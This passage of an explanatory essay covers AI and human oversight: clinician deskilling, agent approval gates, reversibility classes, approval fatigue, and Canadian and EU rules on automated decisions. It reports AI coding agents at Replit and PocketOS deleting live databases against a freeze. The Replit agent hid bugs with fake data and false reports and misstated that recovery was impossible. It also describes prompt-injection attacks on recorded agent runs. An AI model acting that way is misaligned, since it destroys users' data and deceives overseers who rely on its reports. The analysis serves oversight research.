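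The participants' initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so they could still tell a normal heart sound from an abnormal one. But they then changed some of their correct answers to match the AI. They had also become less confident in their initial answers, despite this steady accuracy. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants wrongly doubted themselves rather than the AI.

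A real system would rarely go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a real doctor could examine the patient. The 13-point gap between the groups appeared in only one block of ten cases, and the groups did not differ overall. These results are better evidence that judging first fails to protect people than that it harms them. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of a language model for diagnosis, also found no significant difference between clinicians who consulted the AI first and those who consulted it second. Both groups did better than clinicians using conventional resources.

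### How people and AI perform together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

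According to the summary of the results in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI's own. The paper also notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect, which might have meant that the problem was going away.

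The shortfall seems to persist with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for papers and extracted the data with only small human checks, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The combination did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

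Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. A reanalysis of the 2024 data, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that human–AI teams tended to outperform both the person and the AI working alone when people saw explanations and learned how their decisions had turned out. Giving explanations without this feedback was associated with worse results. These findings are tentative because the original experiments were not designed to test the effect of feedback.

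The comparison with "the better of the two" also assumes that a hospital knows which is better. To know that, it has to keep measuring what its doctors can do alone and notice if the AI gets worse.

### Why the ability may fade

Budzyń and colleagues think that regular use of AI made the Polish doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI. Lack of practice explains the Polish results poorly, since the doctors did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, not many fewer than before. Lapsed attention would probably recover faster than lost skill, which fits the Norwegian results. Years without unaided work might still do lasting damage, but neither study lasted long enough to test that.

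Better systems also give doctors less reason to check. A doctor who reviews 20 AI results a day meets, on average, one error a day if one result in 20 is wrong, but only one every 100 working days if one in 2,000 is wrong, and her checks in between find nothing. Her chance of catching any given error may therefore fall as the system improves. The earlier test for a reviewer treated that chance as fixed, so it may overstate what she contributes to a very accurate system.

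A third problem develops as staff change. If 7% of a hospital's endoscopists leave each year and every replacement has trained only with AI, then after ten years fewer than half of the endoscopists will have learned to work without it, and after twenty years fewer than a quarter. The Norwegian trial is little reassurance about these replacements, because even its less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving AI to trainees first because it helps them most, but trainees have not yet learned to do the task unaided.

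### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, they have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that anyone could predict the effects well enough, so he recommended keeping decisions easy to correct.

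An inspector like the one in the demolition example could not have told the Polish clinics in advance how AI would affect their doctors, because the effect appeared only after the doctors had used it. The researchers saw the effect only because the trial kept switching the AI off. A clinic that used AI every day would have had no unaided results to compare.

Lost skill can also make AI look more useful than it is. The detection rate at the Polish clinics was 28.4% before AI was introduced, and afterwards it was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without. A manager who compared only the two later figures might have concluded that the clinic couldn't do without AI, even though it had brought no improvement on the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in the unaided group had already grown used to it.

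### Ways to keep the choice open

A hospital group can introduce AI at a few sites and compare them with the rest before expanding its use. Meanwhile, patients at the other sites miss whatever benefit the AI brings. On the raw Norwegian figures, less experienced doctors waiting for the AI would find polyps of 5 millimetres or more in about 76 fewer patients per 1,000. Experienced doctors would lose nothing measurable by waiting. The group could therefore start with the less experienced doctors, who benefit most, provided it monitors how their skills develop.

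The Polish doctors' detection fell even though they regularly worked without AI. Longer unaided periods might preserve skill better than alternating days, since the Norwegian doctors held their level over a whole phase without AI, but nobody has compared the two schedules. A less demanding form of practice is to ask doctors to judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, though this takes extra time. Schlicker and colleagues think it may preserve skill even though it did not improve accuracy in their experiment.

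Seeded errors are wrong answers that a hospital inserts deliberately to see whether staff catch them. If the system errs once in 2,000 cases and the hospital seeds one case in 100, a doctor sees about 20 planted errors for every real one, so checking finds an error more often. The hospital should use old cases with confirmed diagnoses, because a planted error in a live case could harm a patient. The main drawbacks are the time spent on those cases and the risk that doctors become suspicious of correct answers. The heart-sound experiment was in effect such a test, and it showed that seeded errors can expose a weakness. It is unknown whether they also correct it, though the reanalysis of feedback suggests that hospitals should tell doctors afterwards which planted errors they missed.

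A hospital needs to keep paying enough staff who can do the whole job themselves. If AI lets five radiologists do the work of ten, those five can cover only half the cases when it fails, however skilled they are. The department behind Robodebt, for example, had to rely on temporary staff. No trial has shown how many experienced people an organisation must keep.

The hospital can test its fallback by switching the AI off and measuring the results, as the Norwegian trial did. A short drill would show whether the staff can manage the workload, but not whether they miss more growths. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies in each phase to detect a change of 5 percentage points. A clinic that did ten unaided colonoscopies a month would take almost six years to collect that many, so such clinics would have to pool their results.

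Hospitals also need a way to notice that the AI has failed. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers track changes in a system's output, something a busy doctor can't do. But in their own experiment, tracking how often the AI called a recording abnormal would not have revealed the failure. The count was six of the first ten recordings, then seven, six and five, so it would have looked steady even when every answer was wrong. Someone would have had to compare the answers with confirmed diagnoses.

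### When to accept the loss

All of these precautions have drawbacks, and the patients who are worse off may not be the ones who benefit. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients with AI. Without AI, they find adenomas in 25% if they have kept in practice and 20% if they haven't. A hospital that examines 10,000 patients a year and does a tenth of the examinations unaided will miss adenomas in 50 patients a year that it would have found with AI. If it has to work without AI for a whole year, it will find adenomas in 500 more patients than if its doctors hadn't kept in practice. Practice is worthwhile if such a year comes more often than about one year in ten. If practice preserves only half of the difference in skill, the threshold rises to three years in ten.

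For a system that is much better than any doctor and very unlikely to be withdrawn, the hospital should probably let doctors lose the skill. In the 2024 meta-analysis, adding a person to a better AI usually made the result worse, so preserving doctors' ability to overrule it may preserve a source of errors. A second AI system, built separately and checked against confirmed diagnoses, might be a better fallback than doctors who practise one day in ten. It would need different training data, since two systems trained on the same data may fail on the same patients.

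Colonoscopy has not reached that point. The AI gave no measurable benefit to experienced doctors in Norway, and a doctor still has to steer the camera and remove the polyps. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of these systems, notes that nobody yet knows whether finding more tiny polyps prevents deaths. It also reports that doctors using AI remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which can mean procedures that prevent no cancer. A hospital that let its doctors' skills lapse now might not get those skills back, and the benefit it would get in exchange is still uncertain.

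## AI agents that act on live systems: asking before what cannot be undone

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using software tools. It can delete a file or send a payment without anyone else doing anything, whereas an endoscopist who uses AI still removes the polyp herself. Anyone who wants to stop a mistake usually has to do so before the agent acts.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reconstructs what happened from his posts. He had a prototype within hours, and on 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. The next day he complained that the agent was covering up bugs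 with fake data and false reports, and the agent then deleted his live database.

The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had told the agent not to change code without his permission, and the project was under a "code and action freeze". Afterwards the agent produced messages stating that it had panicked and run unauthorised commands. A language model generates an account of its own conduct in the same way as any other text, so the account may not describe the real cause.

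The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he tried anyway and succeeded. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's documentation, the rollback feature covers database changes. The deletion was therefore reversible, but a user who trusted the agent's answer would have lost the data.

The freeze failed because it was only an instruction. The software had no approval gate, a point at which an agent must stop until a person permits the next action. Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July and reported that the agent broke it within seconds. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of test databases from live ones, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is probably the most useful change because it keeps the agent from accessing live data.

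In April 2026, PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database and recent backups in nine seconds. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent found a mismatched credential and tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an access token it had come across, and nobody at PocketOS had realised the token allowed this. The Verge warns that some of these details come from the chatbot's own account.

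The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to notice and step in. The backups didn't help because they were on the same volume as the live data, and Railway's system let one command wipe both without asking for confirmation, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Staff rebuilt what they could by hand, and the data was eventually recovered.

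### Permission and reversibility

The token gave the agent permission to delete the volume. Permission determines which tools an agent may use, but not whether anyone can undo the result. For example, an agent with permission to write to a database can add a row, which is easy to remove, or overwrite the only record of a customer's address.

The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools, lets a tool's maker give it labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) argue that such labels leave out how someone would recover from a mistake, and propose five classes instead. The examples below come from their tests of Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files, and SQLite, a small database program.

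| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading the changes selected for the next version in Git | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Saving a new version in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further step, at a known and limited cost, that leaves an acceptable result | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
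| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Cancelling the selection of changes in Git | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or make up for it | Overwriting rows in a database | Never act without explicit approval |

Creating a table is R2 because deleting it can leave an empty internal table behind, which most people would accept. Cancelling a selection in Git is R3 because it can lose information. If someone selected a file and then kept editing it, selecting it again picks up the edited version instead of the one first selected. Overwriting rows is R4 because the change takes effect immediately, so a later undo command has nothing to cancel.

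Exact restoration, which R1 requires, has three conditions.

1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever is relying on the restoration already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An organisation can sometimes move an action into R1 by meeting these conditions itself. For example, if it saves the old rows before the agent overwrites them, it can write them back. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the software must confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts, and if the copy fails, the action returns to its original class. PocketOS's backups would not have counted as such a copy, because the command that deleted the live data also deleted them.

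### An email and a shared file

If an agent emails a company's price list to the wrong client, a backup can restore the sender's mailbox, but the client still has the prices. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar classification and calls a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction.

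Each view fits some emails. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time if the recipient sees it before setting out, but it can't undo the disclosure of a price to a competitor. Software that detects only that the agent is about to send an email can't tell these cases apart. R4 is the safer default, but it means asking about many harmless messages.

Restoring a backup can also erase later work. Suppose an agent makes a mistake while rewriting one paragraph of a shared report, and a colleague then corrects a different paragraph. Restoring the copy from before the agent's edit removes both the mistake and the colleague's correction.

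Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing an agent's edit in this situation, each on four small text files. Restoring the whole saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. The second method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since, so it kept the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place. The third method, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy with the later versions. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it made no change, and someone would have to choose between the two edits.

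The same problem was harder to spot in their database test. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state. Comparing the database before and after would have shown a perfect recovery, even though the other person's row was gone.

### Testing the classes

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers, putting 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. They could compare 481 of these labels with those available under the Model Context Protocol, and 118 differed. A company relying on the protocol's labels would have skipped approval for 20 tools that needed it under the classes, and required approval for 41 that did not.

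Those figures depend on the classes being right, which is doubtful. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, agreeing with the existing label for 75, choosing a higher class for 67 and a lower one for six. Sufi agreed with only one of the 31 labels in R1, the class in which an agent may change something without asking first. Sufi's ratings were not independent either, because an AI system proposed the class for 139 of them and Sufi approved the proposals in batches, a kind of approval that worries critics of human oversight.

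Whether an action can be undone sometimes depends on the computer. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab containing an unsaved form, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their approval gate to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. In 949 of these, the researchers who made the recordings had planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of those to a particular action. Their gate requires approval for any action in R2 or above. Once the agent has read any data, the gate also treats every action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

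| Rule | Attack actions stopped for approval, of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Waghmare and Sufi's gate | 29 | 1,904 |

The gate stopped 11 more cases than the simpler write rule, with only nine extra requests. All 11 came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks, since a web address can itself carry data out. When Waghmare and Sufi counted such visits as ordinary reading, their gate stopped 18 cases, the same as the simpler rule. In this sample, then, the gain came from watching for leaks, not from judging reversibility more finely. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the classes didn't reduce the number of requests either.

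The study, a preprint, replays recorded runs. It shows where a gate would have asked for approval, but not what a person would have answered or what the agent would have done after a refusal. It therefore can't show that the gate would have prevented any harm.

### Looking for a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for an inverse action before it lets an agent act. An expert first writes down which tools reverse which others, how confident she is in each pairing, and how much a partial remedy would lose. When the agent proposes a change, the program looks for steps that would reverse it and scores each one. An exact inverse scores w, the expert's confidence in the pairing. A partial remedy scores w × (1 − loss), and a step with no remedy scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the action if that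 score is below 0.8.

Suppose an agent tries to book a flight. If the expert's confidence is 0.95 and she sets the loss from cancelling at 0.1, the booking scores 0.855 and goes ahead. If she sets the loss at 0.2, it scores 0.76 and the program blocks it.

Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the model that scored best without the guard fell from 0.66 to 0.54. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so a lower score might be acceptable in exchange for safety. But the tested version refused outright and never asked anyone, so a customer who understood that a change was final and still wanted it could not have it.

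Taking a snapshot before a destructive action avoids such refusals, but it needs storage and works only for changes that stay inside the organisation. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, copying private files in advance removed just one of the 1,904 requests. Most of the replayed runs were customer service tasks, where a change usually affects someone else. An agent that mostly edits a programmer's local files would probably benefit more.

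Compensating actions are meant for changes that can't simply be reversed. Kang and colleagues describe SagaLLM, a system that writes a remedy for each step while it plans the work, then carries out the remedies in reverse order if a later step fails. If the agent has booked a hotel and the flight is full, it cancels the hotel and pays the fee. A remedy can also fail, and the agent may be as wrong about it as it was about the original step.

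Zhai and colleagues prove that no planning method can avoid having to compensate for a step that conflicts with what the user now wants. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but in practice it means that an agent should leave irreversible steps until last. An agent organising a conference can compare venues and draft the invitations before it pays or sends anything, and one person can then approve the final steps together. When the user changes her mind partway through, their method goes back to just before the earliest step that conflicts with the new request. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, it did about as well as starting again and discarded about a fifteenth as many completed steps.

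Waghmare and Sufi describe earlier research that tried to build this caution into the agent's training. Eysenbach and colleagues taught agents to avoid states they could not reliably leave, and Krakovna and colleagues penalised side effects that made previously reachable states unreachable.

### Approval without reading

Every approval gate adds delay. If each request in Waghmare and Sufi's replay had waited ten minutes for an answer, the average harmless run would have taken about 16 minutes longer. An agent working overnight might stop at its first request and do nothing until morning.

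A person can shorten the delay by approving requests without reading them. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission requests, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe.

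Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose company's database was at risk. Anthropic also sells the product and published the result to explain why it was replacing most requests with the classifier. Even so, low stakes alone do not easily explain the drop during a session, since the stakes were the same at the start.

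When users catch few dangerous commands, each catch takes many hours of reading. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a user spends ten seconds on each request. She spends about 20 hours reading for every dangerous command she stops, or about 56 hours if she catches only 5%. By the earlier test for a reviewer, this could still be worthwhile if the command would destroy a company's records, but not if it would overwrite a scratch file.

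Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off an agent's permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change to some code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history. Only she knows what she meant, which is a good reason to ask her. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

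### Agents that weaken their overseers

Overseeing agents may do more than tire people. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that it also damages the abilities that oversight requires. The user has to do her own work while checking plans, commands and results that arrive faster than she can read them, so she falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. Since the agent now does the underlying work, she also gets less practice at it and becomes worse at spotting the agent's errors. Mitchell and colleagues connect this with Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony" that better automation leaves its operators less prepared for the rare cases in which they must take over.

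Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and use it in further training. Because tired users approve whatever is easy to approve, this training would favour confident summaries and plans that leave out awkward details. Later users would then review the agent's plans even less carefully, without anyone having intended it.

This is a position paper, and nobody has yet shown the whole loop operating. Some of its evidence comes from developers' descriptions of their own boredom and from a study of brain activity during essay writing, a very different task from supervising a coding agent. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue but provides little evidence about lost skill, because testers can't have forgotten how to program within one session. A break may restore attention but not knowledge, so the remedy depends on which is lost. The colonoscopy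 studies also leave unclear whether doctors lose skill or only concentration.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine's user judges results, whereas an agent's user has to authorise steps in a plan that is already running. The Claude Code figures suggest that many users have adapted by switching the requests off. Another objection is that clearer explanations would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but they note that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust.

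One of their remedies is to have the user record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, but this did not help the physicians who judged heart sounds. Seeded errors, which hospitals could also use, look more promising, at least for finding out who has stopped reading. Anthropic's experiment shows that they can work with coding agents. Another proposal is to give the review to someone who doesn't benefit from a quick approval. An employer could also track how long reviewers spend on each request, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data for other purposes.

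They also recommend reviewing related actions together. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they seem to read plans more carefully, though some may reject a plan only because they have changed their minds about the work. A plan is also a poor guide if the agent departs from it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan. The agent at PocketOS was doing a routine task when it deleted the volume, and a sensible plan for that task would not have mentioned deleting anything.

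### Gates at the irreversible steps

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, places human checkpoints at irreversible steps. People should then get fewer requests for approval and have more attention for each. The reduction may be smaller than hoped, since even the rule limited to severe actions triggered 1,087 requests in Waghmare and Sufi's 1,209 harmless runs. But those agents mostly changed orders and bookings, and an agent that drafts documents would reach fewer irreversible steps.

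The checkpoints work only if something recognises an irreversible step when the agent reaches it. An agent that is confident it is repairing a test system has no reason to ask, much as the robot in the off-switch game has no reason to defer to its owner when it is certain what the owner wants. It is therefore safer to put the checkpoint in the system that carries out the deletion than in the agent that requests it. Railway could have required a person to confirm the command through a channel that the agent's token could not access.

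It could also have kept the deleted volume for 48 hours before erasing it. This uses some storage but doesn't depend on anyone reading a request carefully. Whoever notices the missing data can then restore it, with better information than a reviewer would have had in advance. An email program can similarly hold outgoing messages for a few minutes, but once the price list has reached the client, it is too late for approval to help.

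## Canadian and European law: tying human review to the stakes

Singapore's advice to put checkpoints at irreversible steps is voluntary, but Canada's federal government has bound its own departments to a related rule since April 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that make administrative decisions about people or businesses, or assessments that feed into them. It applies even when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

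The directive sorts systems into four levels. In the text of April 2023, the main differences are as follows.

| Level | Typical effects | Who decides a case | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | The software may decide alone | Nobody in particular |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | The software may decide alone | Nobody in particular |
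| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision | The department's most senior official |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The requirement that a person make the decision starts at Level III and is the same at Level IV. Scrutiny of the system as a whole increases at Level IV, because ministers have to approve it.

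### How a system gets its level

A department fills in a questionnaire about its own system. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 77. A system with up to 25% of the risk points is in Level I, up to 50% in Level II, up to 75% in Level III, and above that in Level IV. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, for measures such as consultations, audit trails and appeal routes, deducts 15% from its risk score.

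That deduction can remove the requirement for a human decision-maker. A system with 95 risk points has 56% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. After the deduction it has about 81 points, or 48%, and drops to Level II, where the software may decide alone. Audit trails and appeals prevent some harm, but they don't make an irreversible effect reversible.

Reversibility adds very little to the score. If the answers run from 1 point for "reversible" to 4 for "irreversible", as the four levels suggest, going from one extreme to the other adds 3 points out of 169, less than 2 percentage points. The impact questions together are worth 52 points, slightly less than the 55 for questions about data. A system with the highest possible impact score and no other points would score 31% and belong in Level II. An older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment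 tool* described the levels as differing in reversibility and duration. The current edition also lists the system's context and the risks of its data, which describes the scoring more accurately.

The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. So a department that doesn't know whether it can undo its decisions would record them as reversible. This is backwards, because under Sunstein's precautionary principle the department should be willing to pay something to find out before committing itself.

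### A work-permit tool

In 2023 Canada's immigration department, IRCC, published an assessment of two tools that sort work-permit applications from people already in the country. The tools pick out routine applications and find those applicants eligible, but they can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision. Officers assess the more complex applications from the start.

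IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) gives the tools 52 risk points and places them in Level II. The 35 mitigation points did not lower that score. The breakdown below groups the risk points by subject.

| Subject | Points |
|---|---|
| Data | 22 |
| Automation and its impact | 20 |
| The project and its context | 9 |
| Type of decision | 1 |

Only 8 of the 52 points came from questions about how severe, lasting and reversible the effects would be. IRCC scored 4 points because one part of the department had built the tools for another to use, but only 1 for reversibility. If it had scored the current maximum of 52 for impact and kept its other 32 points, its total would be 84, just short of Level III on the current scale. This comparison is rough because the questionnaire has changed since 2023.

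IRCC called the effects reversible because a refused applicant has 90 days to re-apply and can ask the Federal Court to review the refusal. It also approves many people it previously refused. But a successful second application doesn't give back months of lost wages. In its summary of a study of the Canadian process, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites an immigration lawyer who said the department's use of such systems can affect, among other things, whether people have to separate from their spouses or children.

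IRCC's better argument is that the tools can only approve applications, much as Georgia's jurors can use their discretion only to show leniency. The main remaining risk is that officers will count the lack of an automated approval against an applicant. IRCC trains officers not to do this.

The one-way design also explains why IRCC could answer both that the stakes of the decisions were very high and that the tools had little or no impact on anyone's economic interests. The second answer describes the tools' own contribution, and most of the impact score depends on answers of that kind. IRCC kept officers in charge of every final decision, although the directive did not require this at Level II.

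### Compliance, criticism and amendments

By late September 2023, IRCC had published seven assessments, more than any other department. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a written reply to a member of Parliament, puts all seven systems in Level II, including one that helps process applications from privately sponsored refugees. None of the assessments therefore triggered the duty to have a person decide. The reply also states that nobody had found the department or any employee in breach of the directive.

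Departments have a reason to score themselves low, since Level III requires a second expert reviewer, the top official's approval and a human decision in every case. The seven results don't prove that IRCC did so. At least in the work-permit case, the scoring rule produces Level II from plausible answers. The weakness seems to lie more in the questionnaire than in how IRCC completed it.

Other departments have published few assessments. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* counted 22 across the government by August 2024, including one for a system that looks for explosives in air cargo. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for software meant to clear a backlog of employment insurance claims records the department's answers that the software replaced a human decision and had reversible, brief effects. The officials behind Robodebt could have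 given the same answers, because a government can refund the money it collects.

*AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the advocacy group AIGS Canada, calls for much stricter rules for advanced AI, modelled on those for nuclear power and aviation. It proposes continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. These rules would be excessive for a tool that can only approve work permits, but not for a system that could end someone's income without anyone looking at the file.

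The government has amended the directive three times, most recently on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The government's 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, proposed that people be able to override the software at every level. Departments would also have to record overrides and complaints and use them to find faults. Allegheny County might have found its broken risk scores much sooner with such a record. The government's summary of the 2025 amendments mentions better testing and monitoring but not overrides.

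### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR applies this one test rather than sorting decisions into levels, and it allows three exceptions.

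1. The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their side and contest the decision.

The word "solely" means an organization could try to avoid the rule by adding an employee who approves whatever the software produces. The EU's Court of Justice considered a version of this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have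 been left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to.

The ruling leaves open how strongly a lender must rely on a credit score for the ruling to apply. The legal scholar De Cooman reads it as covering lenders who rely exclusively, or almost exclusively, on the score. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal nearly every time. The ruling would be harder to apply to a European hotline whose staff, like Allegheny's, rejected a third of the investigations that the software labeled "mandatory". How often staff override the software can therefore help determine which law applies.

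A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who can't find out how the organisation reached it. *France*, a commentary by the law firm Rödl & Partner, describes a February 2025 ruling in which the Court weighed the right to an explanation against trade secrets. A company that claims its method is confidential must still give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

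Regulators have begun to enforce Article 22 with large penalties. The privacy-software company Dastra reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automated decisions about drivers, including deactivating their accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings without real human intervention. Uber could reactivate an account in seconds, but the driver may already have missed a rent payment while the account was inactive.

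Article 22 applies according to how significant a decision's effects are, and reversibility can influence that assessment only indirectly. It also doesn't specify when human intervention must happen, so a driver might be able to appeal to a person only after losing their account.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Commission put this proposal in a separate bill from the AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's AI rules. The European Parliament approved its text of the AI Omnibus in June 2026 in the resolution *Simplification de la mise en œuvre des règles harmonisées concernant l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), which concerns changes to the AI Act and an aviation regulation. The package therefore did not change Article 22.

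### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness and assessing asylum claims. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list and sets out eleven criteria for it to consider. One is how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome, given the technical means available. Under the same article, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible.

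This presumption works against the kind of answer Canadian departments give. Under Article 7, the Commission could not treat a wrongful refusal that violated a fundamental right as easily reversible merely because the applicant can apply again. The rule is sensible because people who run a system tend to think about reversing the decision rather than its consequences. However, it governs only which uses are added to the list, and ten other criteria also count.

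Once a use is on the list, Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so they could be stricter for irreversible acts. However, Article 14 doesn't mention reversibility as a factor.

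Under Article 14, if a system identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces to a database, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Two reviewers who would each catch 80% of false matches would together catch 96% if their mistakes were independent, but two people looking at the same blurred photograph will probably make some of the same mistakes. EU or national law can drop the requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could send someone to jail or out of the country.

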